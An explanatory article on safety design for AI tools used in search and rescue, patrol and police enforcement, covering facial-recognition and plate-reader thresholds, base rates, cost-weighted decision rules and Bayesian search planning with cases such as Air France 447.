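# Safety Design for AI That Directs Search, Patrol and Enforcement

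## How AI outputs become physical actions

Police forces, rescue services and wildlife agencies use AI systems to help decide where to send people and whom to stop. The output may be a map of where a lost hiker is likely to be, or a match between a passing face and a photograph of a wanted person. In response, a rescue team walks up one valley instead of another, or officers surround a car. Safety design for these systems covers choices that determine what happens when the output is wrong, such as how much evidence an alert needs, who checks it before anyone acts on it, and when an organisation should switch the system off.

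### Search, patrol and enforcement

In search, the output is usually a place. *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue Using An Agent-Based Approach* (Ewers, Anderson and Thomson, 2024) describes a model that simulates many lost people to map where a missing walker may be. Each simulated walker starts near where the real one was last seen and heads for a path, a building, trees or water, in proportions based on records of where rescuers found solo hikers. The places where the simulated walkers end up form a heat map. Anderson said in the University of Glasgow's *Computer model that 'thinks' like a missing person* (2025) that the model needs more development and validation before real use.

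Other search software looks for the person directly. In June 2026, two hikers failed to return from a track in Australia's Snowy Mountains, and a drone team joined the search after dark. Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), the state fire service, reported that software detected the pair in the bush and the drone's thermal camera zoomed in to confirm. The operator then turned on a spotlight to direct the ground crew.

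Patrol systems spread a limited number of officers or rangers over a large area. PredPol, once the most widely used crime-forecasting software in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict property crime in boxes about 500 feet across, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*. The US National Academies report that police using maps of this kind received the high-risk boxes along with advice to patrol them or leave a police car there. PAWS uses a similar idea to plan anti-poaching patrols in wildlife reserves. Newer tools also guide patrols in real time. In November 2026, Dubai Police demonstrated one that recommends routes to live emergencies and waiting positions for cars, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (2026).

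Enforcement systems compare what a camera records with a list or a pattern. Face recognition checks passers-by against photographs of wanted people, and number-plate readers check cars against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Weapon detectors search security video for guns. In October 2025, one of them mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore.

### From the camera to the arrest

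Live facial recognition is a convenient example of how an output leads to action because London's main police force publishes a log of its use. The sensor is a camera in a public place. Software finds each face in the picture and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares the template with those of people on a watchlist. A watchlist is one kind of gallery, which is a set of stored images that software searches for a face. Each comparison produces a similarity score, the algorithm's measure of how alike the two images are. According to UK Parliament POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, the software disregards scores below a chosen threshold. A score above it produces an alert, and police near the camera decide what to do. The operator receives and interprets the alert, and the responder acts on it in the street, although one officer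 may do both jobs.

On 18 March 2026 the police ran live facial recognition cameras for five and a quarter hours on the High Road in Wood Green, north London. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a watchlist of 17,338 people, a threshold of 0.64 and an estimated 31,360 faces seen. The system raised 22 alerts. Police classed 20 as correct, one of them unconfirmed, and two as false. Officers made ten arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on eleven alerts. Police had classed at least nine of those eleven as correct, but the log doesn't record why officers let the people go. It also doesn't record misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

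The Los Angeles police kept much poorer records of what their number-plate readers led to. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2026) examined August and September 2025, when the city's cameras read plates 210,568,103 times. Cameras inside police cars generated about 50,180 alerts for 5,911 different plates. Dividing alerts by reads would be misleading, because the reads come from the whole network and the alerts only from the in-car cameras. An alert did not immediately show officers why a plate was on the list, and they had to look that up before approaching the car.

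Officers could choose only one outcome per alert from a menu in the logging software. If they chose nothing, the software entered "no action taken", and 4,575 alerts were logged under that entry. For another 1,182, the entry did not match what had happened, often because several police cars had attended the same incident and officers in each had logged an outcome. The reviewers concluded that they could not accurately determine the overall outcomes, but they did establish some of the benefits. Police recovered 337 stolen cars, and 68 stops led to 74 arrests.

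If officers cover a box marked on a patrol map and no crime occurs there, an incident log cannot show whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred the crime.

### Errors and base rates

A false alarm occurs when a system signals something that is not there, or points to the wrong person or place. A miss occurs when the system fails to signal something that is there. Misses can be common even when the sensor is in the right place. In *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame (2026) simulated drone searches using three real cases from Yosemite National Park. A drone looking at the map cell that held the lost person had only about a 40% chance of detecting them, partly because of tree cover.

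The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert, returns a match or recommends an action. Lowering it catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Maria Lungu and Steven L. Johnson of the University of Virginia write in Salon that vendors or agencies often choose the threshold quietly, although it shapes when police action begins.

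Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. People easily confuse it with the false-alarm rate, which has a different denominator. The two false alerts at Wood Green amount to 0.006% of the faces, which is the figure in the police log, and to 9% of the alerts. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the 9%. (Wood Green was a bad day by this measure. Most rows in the log show no false alerts at all.)

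Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of cases the system examines that contain what it is looking for. Suppose a gun detector views a million people a day, raises one false alarm per 100,000 views and catches 95% of guns, and one gun appears every 100 days. The detector would raise 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 false alarms and 0.95 ÷ 100 = 0.0095 true alerts a day, so about one alert in 1,050 would be real.

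The general formula is precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate (here one in 100 million), *c* is the share of real cases that the system catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate per view. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Invented detector | False alerts per day | True alerts per day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 0.0095 | 1 in 1,050 |
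| Catches every gun | 10 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One false alarm per million views | 1 | 0.0095 | 1 in 106 |
| One gun every day | 10 | 0.95 | 1 in 12 |

Detecting every gun would barely improve precision, but using the same detector somewhere with 100 times as many guns would improve it roughly ninetyfold. Even without either change, the detector could be useful, depending on what follows an alert. An operator could review ten video clips a day in a few minutes, but sending armed officers to ten innocent people a day would be hard to defend.

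Real deployments vary in the same way. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a page by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. One alert is far too few to estimate precision from. By contrast, POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 (99.5%) were true. The difference is probably due partly to who walks past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police mostly puts its cameras in places that it classes as crime hotspots, while a station concourse may contain very few people on any watchlist.

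Calibration matters for systems that attach a probability to their output. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, over many searches, the missing person should turn out to have been in about 30% of the areas that a well-calibrated search map marked 30%. A facial recognition similarity score is not the probability of a correct match. The Metropolitan Police's threshold in 2024–25 was 0.6, and 99.5% of the alerts were correct, so a score of 0.6 can hardly have meant a 60% chance of a match. In a place where nobody on the watchlist walks by, every alert is wrong, however high its score.

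### The world, the model and the record

An output can be wrong because the situation is hard to observe, because the model was trained on too few similar cases, or because the record it relies on is out of date. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a designer has to know which one applies.

Searches ordinarily involve uncertainty about the world. Scottish mountain rescuers use a six-digit grid reference to report where a missing person was last seen, and Ewers and colleagues treat that position as uncertain by up to 100 metres in each direction, or about 141 metres overall. The area to search then grows as the person walks for hours. Knowing how hikers behave narrows it only somewhat. Among 130 solo hikers in the data they used, rescuers found 41% on open ground and 23% at buildings. Searching reduces this kind of uncertainty. If a team searches a wood thoroughly and finds nobody, the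 person is more likely to be elsewhere on the map.

Uncertainty about the model does not shrink in that way. The largest database of search and rescue cases has only about 50,000 records, many without a location. Ewers set out to train a machine-learning system on past cases but found too little information. Designers fill such gaps with assumptions. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame give equal weight to five models of lost-person behaviour, which they call a reasonable default when there is no learned combination. The Glasgow parameters come from solo hikers, so a map for a child or somebody with dementia would need different ones. Face matching has a similar problem. POST cites 2025 tests of one algorithm used by British police in which Black women had the highest false match rate, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8.

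Even a perfect sensor and a perfect model can produce a false alert if the record is wrong. In the Los Angeles review, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but later investigation showed that the cars were not stolen. That is roughly one such alert for every two stolen cars recovered, although poor logging makes any ratio approximate. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes a police reply blaming late updates, for instance by another jurisdiction or by an owner who had got the car back. The headline goes further than the review, which does not count how many of the 161 alerts ended in a stop. Checking the record itself, ideally with whoever made the entry, would have helped.

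### What changes when people act

Some of the harm from a wrong output is permanent. Lungu and Johnson describe how police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, at gunpoint after face recognition software wrongly linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent five months in jail, which clearing her name later could not undo. The fraud had already happened, so a quick arrest seems to have been unnecessary.

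In other cases time really is short, and checking uses some of it. Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame note that a lost person's chance of survival falls rapidly with time. A few minutes of checking make almost no difference in a fraud inquiry, but they may matter a good deal in a search on a cold mountain, or when a camera appears to show a gun in a school.

The risk also falls on people who had no part in choosing the system, including passengers and other road users, whether or not the alert is right. In the stops that Los Angeles police class as high-risk, officers typically call for backup and an aircraft, draw their weapons and shout commands to everyone in the car. They used these tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, and nine alerts led to vehicle pursuits, one of which involved a collision. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, officers held a couple at gunpoint with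 their six-week-old baby in the back of the car after a camera misread a plate, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a list from a law firm that campaigns on the issue. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* reports more than a dozen wrongful stops that its journalists verified in six months.

Raising a detector's alert threshold can also cause harm. If the threshold is so high that the detector never fires, it will never send armed police to an innocent person, but it will also never find a gun. In search operations, the harms of acting and of waiting are closer in size, because a search leader has a limited number of people to send. Waiting for a better map and following a bad one into the wrong valley both use up hours in which the missing person may still be alive.

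## Weighing the two kinds of error and setting the evidence each action needs

Setting a threshold means trading false alarms against misses. Decision theory has a short rule for choosing the threshold, which needs only estimates of how bad a false alarm would be and how bad a miss would be.

### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is right, given everything the operator knows. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of doing nothing about a real case, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Acting then costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because the alert is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Doing nothing costs *pM* on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

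*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to value either in pounds. It is 50% if the two are equally bad, 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad.

Suppose a child is missing and a search team could fly a drone over a gully. A wasted flight takes about ten minutes of the crew's time. If the search leader thinks that leaving a child in the gully overnight would be 1,000 times as bad as a wasted flight, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. The leader should also allow for the drone missing the child. In the simulated Yosemite searches, a drone over the right map cell had only about a 40% chance of detecting the person. A flight would prevent only 40% of the harm on average, so *M* falls from 1,000 to 400 and the threshold rises to about 0.25%. Nearly any gully near where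 the child was last seen would still meet that threshold. With one drone and twenty gullies, the team also has to rank them, since searching one delays the rest.

The threshold for an armed stop can be much higher. Suppose a number-plate reader flags a car as stolen and officers could stop it with guns drawn. If the police judge that holding an innocent family at gunpoint is 50 times as bad as letting a stolen car go for the day, the threshold is 50 ÷ 51, or about 98%. The figure of 50 is invented, but the Los Angeles records suggest that plate alerts can fall far short of such a threshold. Reviewers there found roughly one alert on a car that was not stolen for every two stolen cars recovered, so an alert with a correctly read plate may be right only about two-thirds of the time. That is enough to justify following the car or phoning whoever reported it stolen, but far too low for drawn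 guns. The threshold would be much lower if police had reason to think the driver was on the way to shoot somebody, because *M* would be enormous.

The rule requires a probability, but face recognition software produces a similarity score. Police can estimate the probability that an alert is correct by recording how often past alerts with the same score proved correct in similar places. To decide whether to raise the threshold, they need to study the alerts just above it, because those are the ones a slightly higher threshold would remove. Even if 99.5% of all alerts are correct, the lowest-scoring ones might be correct only half the time.

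### A ladder of actions

Police can usually respond to an alert with steps short of an arrest. Suppose live facial recognition flags a man in a shopping street as wanted for robbery, and that losing the real suspect would do 20 units of harm. The table gives an invented figure for the harm of taking each step with the wrong man, and the threshold that follows from the formula.

| Step | Cost if he is the wrong man | Take the step above |
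|---|---|---|
| Look again at the two images | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Turn another camera on him | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Send an unarmed officer to observe him | 1 | 5% |
| Stop and question him | 20 | 50% |
| Arrest him | 400 | 95% |

A single threshold cannot serve all five steps. If the software raised alerts only at 95% or above, it would suppress many that an operator could have resolved at a glance. If it raised alerts at 0.05% and officers treated every alert as grounds for arrest, almost everyone they arrested would be innocent. The software's threshold should therefore suit the least burdensome step, provided that people take the steps in order.

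The table also understates the thresholds for the later steps, because it compares each step with doing nothing. The alternative to an immediate arrest is usually to check first. If checking takes two minutes and carries a 5% risk of losing the man, going straight to the arrest avoids an expected loss of only 1 unit (5% of 20). With *M* at 1 and *F* at 400, the threshold for arresting without a check is 400 ÷ 401, or 99.75%.

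Having an operator check alerts before officers act on them can greatly reduce the total loss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts like this one are correct. Ignoring them all gives a loss of 100 × 20 = 2,000 units, and stopping everyone gives a loss of 900 × 20 = 18,000. If an operator first looks at each pair of images and judges 95% of them correctly, officers stop 95 of the right people and 45 of the wrong ones, and miss 5. The loss is then 50 × 20 = 1,000 units for the errors plus 10 for the operator's time, about half the loss from ignoring every alert.

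A check is useful only if some result would change what people do next. It is less useful if it repeats the first mistake, as it may when the operator studies the same blurred picture that misled the software. A second camera at another angle would be more useful. For a suspected gun, the order of the steps may need to change, since an unarmed person sent to look is also in danger.

It also matters whether an action can be reversed. A drone can turn round, and an officer who has only watched someone can walk away, but nobody can undo an arrest. Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury, 26, to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, and police arrested him at home in Southampton, 100 miles away, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). He said he had never been to the city. Big Brother Watch reports that police held him for nine hours. As in the Lipps case,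 the crime was already over, so first asking him where he had been on the day of the burglary would have done the investigation little harm.

### The 2024 reversal

British police have disagreed about how strict a threshold should be. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. An investigator can submit a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

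Wilding and Boffey made the threshold dispute public in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents they obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. In September 2024 a government-commissioned review told police chiefs that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which removed most of the bias but cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

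The police inspectorate gives a different timeline, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. It says the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias about a year later, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner.

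**The police case.** According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. The Home Office treats the results as intelligence. A trained operator and then an investigator compare the images, and both should look for other evidence before anyone acts. The tool also helps to identify missing and dead people. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, agrees in its release *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that the tool can be valuable and proportionate when police use it properly.

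National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the same software on photographs of 401 volunteers, searched against about 180,000 custody images. When the threshold was lowered from 0.85 to 0.80, the software found the right person in 1.6 more of every 100 searches for people in the gallery, but returned a wrong person in 2.5 more of every 100 searches for people who were not. If half of all searches are for people in the gallery, the lower setting is better when a missed match is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a false one (2.5 ÷ 1.6). The last two columns give this break-even ratio for each step down.

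| Threshold lowered | Extra true matches (points) | Extra false matches (points) | Break-even if half of suspects are in the gallery | Break-even if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 21 | 187 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 65 | 585 |

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police use. The "over 99%" figure would fit a threshold of roughly 0.8 or lower in this test. The ratios are only a guide to real searches. The national gallery is about 100 times larger than the test's, which makes false matches more common. Real images are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, so a high threshold probably misses more true matches in real searches than it did in the test.

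Even a ratio of 65 is easy to accept if a false match means an officer spends five minutes looking at photographs, because failing to identify a rapist is far more than 65 times as bad. The ratio is much harder to defend if false matches lead to arrests. So the police case depends mostly on whether officers check matches properly, and hardly at all on the software.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the tool is useful only if its users accept bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and said wrong matches also waste police time. At some settings, the software returned false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women.

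The inspectorate's findings in November 2026 weaken the assurance about checks. Investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting, and about a third of officers did not know that a match does not count as evidence of identification. Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which over-reliance on matches led to inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. But 22 forces sent incomplete audit returns or none, so the small number is limited reassurance. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

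It is also unclear how much the forces lost. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 people from images of unknown suspects, 2,126 through software and the rest through staff, according to figures that Mike Neville, a former detective, obtained and the New Statesman reported. This does not prove that staff could also have identified the 2,126, but when the software misses a match, the identification is sometimes delayed rather than lost. Inspectors found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

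The fall from 56% to 14% is in the share of searches that returned anybody, but the council needed to know how many returned the right person. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and the software did as well on police images as in the laboratory, where it found 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery and made no false matches. Then about 15% of searches (14 ÷ 0.919) were for somebody in the database. The lower threshold would have found nearly all of them, so about 41% of searches would have returned only wrong people. On those assumptions, the forces lost few real leads and many false ones when the threshold was raised. If true matches from poor images were scoring below 0.90, the forces lost many more real leads. The council could have found out by following up a sample of the missing matches before it reversed the change.

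It could also have allowed more than one setting. For a murder, *M* is large enough to justify a long list of candidates and several days of checking them. The same list for a shoplifting case would put many innocent people in front of an investigator who has little time to check each one. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent tests, and Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that police should be able to use it in 2027. A better algorithm would reduce the trade-off, but someone would still have to choose a threshold.

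### How forces choose thresholds for live cameras

Live facial recognition has no legally fixed threshold in Britain, and forces choose their own.

| Force | Software | Threshold | Stated reason or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | NEC | 0.64 since July 2024, at least 0.6 before | Tests found results balanced by ethnicity and sex |
| South Wales Police | NEC | 0.64 | Officers may lower it only "with a full rationale" |
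| Essex Police | Corsight | 55 | One of two studies found no significant bias, and a higher setting would miss more offenders |

The first two rows come from Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The floor of 0.6 goes back to a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, which found that false matches rose at 0.58 and 0.56 and affected Black people more often, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition*.

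The two companies' scores are on different scales, so Essex's 55 is not necessarily more lenient than 0.64. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that the Essex software identified 89% of watchlisted people at a threshold of 55. The Metropolitan Police gave the same figure for its own software at 0.6. Copying a threshold from one system to the other would be a mistake, and Essex seems to have made it at first. Big Brother Watch pointed out that the force had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" based on tests of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

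Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the fullest reasoning of the three. The force commissioned two studies of its software. Both found it best at identifying Black men, but the difference was statistically significant only in the University of Cambridge's study, not in the National Physical Laboratory's. The force asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the results. He advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and against setting it above 55 because of the risk of missing dangerous offenders. A threshold of 51 was possible, but Taylor thought a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms.

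The 1.7% applies to people on the watchlist and the 0.23% to everybody else. If 100,000 people walk past and 100 of them are on the list, the lower threshold would find about 2 more of the 100 and raise about 230 more false alerts. However, the 0.23% appears to come from a test with 180,000 images on the watchlist. The laboratory expects false alerts to fall in proportion to the size of the list, so with 18,000 images there would be about 23 extra false alerts, or roughly 14 for each extra person found. Taylor's advice then implies that missing a wanted person is less than about 14 times as bad as wrongly alerting officers to a passer-by. That is debatable when the list includes people wanted for serious sexual offences and the false alert ends in a short conversation.

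Essex's later results also suggest that 55 may be stricter than necessary. After the force resumed in April 2026, its cameras scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement covered in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate for an 18,000-image watchlist, there would have been about 62 false matches. A smaller watchlist or improved software could explain the difference.

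National guidance on false alerts is permissive. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* suggests that they should usually stay below one per 1,000 people scanned, and lets the senior officer responsible decide what is acceptable. At Wood Green, where the cameras saw about 31,360 faces, there were two false alerts, and that limit would have allowed 31.

### Objections to weighing costs

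The formula adds up harm without regard to who bears it. A low threshold for burglary searches benefits burglary victims, but Choudhury lost a day because of one. Such errors also fall unevenly on the population. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

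One reply is to require a threshold that is acceptable for the group with the most false alarms. The National Physical Laboratory applied this test to the Essex software. At a threshold of 50 with an 18,000-image watchlist, the average false-alert rate met the national guideline but the rate for Black women did not, and the laboratory judged that setting inequitable. Such a requirement does less for a person whom police wrongly stop. Prompt compensation would help that person and give the force a reason to count its mistakes.

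The laboratory also observes that false alerts generally matter more than misses to the people whose faces the system processes. That is probably right, but it leaves out people who are later attacked by an offender the system missed.

Any policy of acting on uncertain alerts implies a ratio between the two harms, even if nobody has written one down and even if, as some people object, the harms have no common scale. A force that makes armed stops on alerts that are right two-thirds of the time is behaving as if a wrongful armed stop were at most twice as bad as letting a stolen car go, a figure few police chiefs would defend in public. The figure "50 times as bad" is made up, but the exact ratio often doesn't matter. For any ratio between 10 and 100, the threshold for an armed stop lies between 91% and 99%, so an alert that is right two-thirds of the time falls short. A rough ratio helps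 much less when the probability that the alert is right lies between 91% and 99%, because the answer then depends on the exact ratio.

The formula also counts only errors. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* quotes David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who is concerned about effects on autonomy and democratic life that would remain even if every match were correct. These effects matter when deciding whether to run the cameras at all, and no threshold would remove them.

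The most serious objection is that rights can bar an action whatever its expected benefit. The formula handles this badly. Making *F* infinite, to represent an absolute right against mistaken arrest, would raise the threshold to 100%, and since evidence is never certain, the police could never arrest anyone. A right not to be arrested without good evidence is workable, and it can set a minimum standard. Police first rule out the steps that the law forbids on the evidence they have, then weigh the two kinds of error to choose among the rest. The minimum matters most in the gravest cases, where a very large *M* would otherwise justify arresting people on weak evidence.

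Legal rights often involve some weighing. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asks how to keep police use of these tools proportionate to the seriousness of the harm, and whether some uses should need more senior approval. Other duties apply however large the benefit, including the duty to consider whether a technology might discriminate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because the force had not met that duty.

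## Turning an uncertain map into a search or patrol plan

To decide where to send a team, a search leader has to consider both where the lost person may be and how likely the team is to find them if it looks in the right place. Search theory combines the two. Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group developed it during the Second World War to hunt submarines (Richardson, 1986, *Search Theory*). Searchers later used it to look for a hydrogen bomb lost in the sea near Spain in 1966 and the sunken submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. The US Coast Guard uses software based on it every day to plan searches for people and boats, and the officers who run the software are not experts in the mathematics (Stone, 2014, *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*).

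### Where to look first

The probability of area is the chance that the person is in a given part of the search region. The probability of detection is the chance that a search of that part finds them if they are there. Multiplying the two gives the chance that searching that part finds the person. Koopman's *The Theory of Search. I. Kinematic Bases* (1956) treats the positions and movements of searcher and target separately from the behaviour of the detecting instrument, such as an eye, a radar or a sonar.

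The best place to search first can be a less likely one, because the chance of finding someone in an area is the chance that they are there multiplied by the chance of spotting them if they are. Suppose a walker has a 50% chance of being in a forest and a 20% chance of being on an open moor. A drone that would spot them 30% of the time among trees and 90% of the time on the moor has a 15% chance of finding them in the forest and an 18% chance on the moor. If both flights take the same time, the drone should search the moor first.

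The leader also has to decide how long to search each place. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) gives the general form of the problem. The region is divided into cells, where *p*(*j*) is the probability that the target is in cell *j*, and *b*(*j*, *z*) is the probability that *z* hours of searching that cell will detect the target if it is there. The best plan divides the available hours among the cells to maximize the sum of *p*(*j*) × *b*(*j*, *z*) over all cells.

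Koopman's original solution assumed that each extra hour spent searching an area cuts the chance of missing the person there by the same factor. Suppose one hour finds the person half the time if they are there, two hours 75% of the time and three hours 87.5%. The probabilities that the person is in areas A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first hour in A adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. A second hour there adds 12.5, while a first hour in B adds 15. A team with three hours should therefore spend one in A, one in B and then another in A, which gives a 52.5% chance of success. Spending all three in A would give 44%. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered Koopman's assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but poor for some others, and derived a rule that works without it.

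### What an empty search shows

After a search finds nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives each area's new probability. If the searched area had probability *p* and the search had a probability of detection *d*, the area's new probability is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*). Dividing the probability of any other area by 1 − *pd* gives its new value. The table shows the result when a team searches A first and finds nothing.

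| Area | Before the search | After, if detection was 0.8 | After, if detection was 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

If the detection probability is 0.8, the team should move to B. If it is 0.3, A is still the most likely place, and the team should search it again if the areas are equally hard to search.

An AI image spotter, software that looks for people in drone pictures, therefore affects the plan even when it raises no alert. If its maker claims it detects 80% of people and it really detects 30%, the leader will send the crew to B while the person is most likely still in A. The next table shows the effect of this error over three sweeps, assuming that the real detection rate is the same everywhere and that each sweep's chance of success is independent of the others.

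| Real detection rate | Rate the leader assumes | Areas searched, in order | Chance of finding the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | A, A, B | 34.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | A, B, C | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | A, B, C | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | A, A, B | 72% |

Overstating the rate loses 4.5 points here and understating it loses 8, so assuming a low rate as a precaution doesn't solve the problem. But overstating it does more harm when the leader decides whether to continue the search. After one sweep of each area, a leader who trusts the 80% will think the team had an 80% chance of finding anyone in the region, when the real chance was 30%. Suppose the leader initially thought there was a 10% chance that the person had left the region, perhaps by getting a lift home. Three empty sweeps would raise that to 36% at the claimed rate but only to 14% at the real one. A leader relying on the claimed rate might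 therefore call off the search while the person is still alive in A.

Errors in a high detection rate, *d*, matter more than they seem to. An empty search multiplies an area's weight by the miss rate, 1 − *d*, which is 0.05 for a detector that finds 95% of people and 0.2 for one that finds 80%. If the maker claims 95% when the truth is 80%, each empty search shrinks the area's weight by a factor of 20 instead of 5.

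The detection rate in the formula should also cover the whole search. The drone has to pass over the right spot, the person has to be visible from the air, the software has to flag them, and the operator has to accept the flag. If those chances are 95%, 50%, 90% and 95%, the probability of detection is about 41%. A test on photographs that all show a visible person measures only the software's 90%.

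The advice to search A again assumes that the second sweep is as likely as the first to detect someone there. Suppose that the drone detects 30% of people overall because it finds 80% of those in clearings and nobody under trees. After one empty sweep, if the person is in A, there is an 89% chance that they are under the trees. A second flight over A would then have about a 4% chance of finding them, against 11% for a flight over B. A is still the most likely place, but it needs searchers on foot.

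### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, calculated that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position, a circle of more than 17,000 square kilometres. Each of the two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to emit sound under water for at least 30 days. Ships towed hydrophones through the area for a month without detecting either beacon.

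BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) records how the agency treated the lack of a beacon signal. It rated the reliability of the search in each square by the equipment's ability to detect a beacon, "assuming that the ULBs [beacons] would work". The next search, in August 2009, used sonar in a strip that the first had not covered. In spring 2010, ships searched a zone that oceanographers had calculated by tracing the drift of bodies and debris backwards. The oceanographers gave the zone a 95% chance of containing the wreck. That search took 52 days, cost about €12 million and found nothing.

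In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone and his colleagues at Metron, an American analysis company, for a new map. They started with three accounts of where the aircraft might have gone down. One spread the probability evenly over the circle, one used nine earlier crashes in which pilots lost control at cruising height, and one used the drift calculations. The analysts weighted these at 35%, 35% and 30%, based partly on judgement, and then updated the map for each unsuccessful search.

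For the hydrophone search, the analysts used a detection probability of 0.77. The equipment alone rated 0.9, but the crash might have broken the beacons, and the analysts put each beacon's chance of surviving at 0.8. If the two beacons either both survived or both broke, the probability of detection was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If each survived or broke independently, it was 0.92. The 0.77 was a weighted average of the two that favoured the lower figure. Data from past crashes suggested that both beacons were very unlikely to fail, according to INFORMS News' *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011), but the analysts doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed neither had worked.

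The wreck was in a high-probability part of that second map. The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck after about a week, 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. In June 2009 a hydrophone had passed about 2,350 metres from one beacon and, the next day, about 2,000 metres from it. The beacon's useful range was 2,000 to 3,000 metres.

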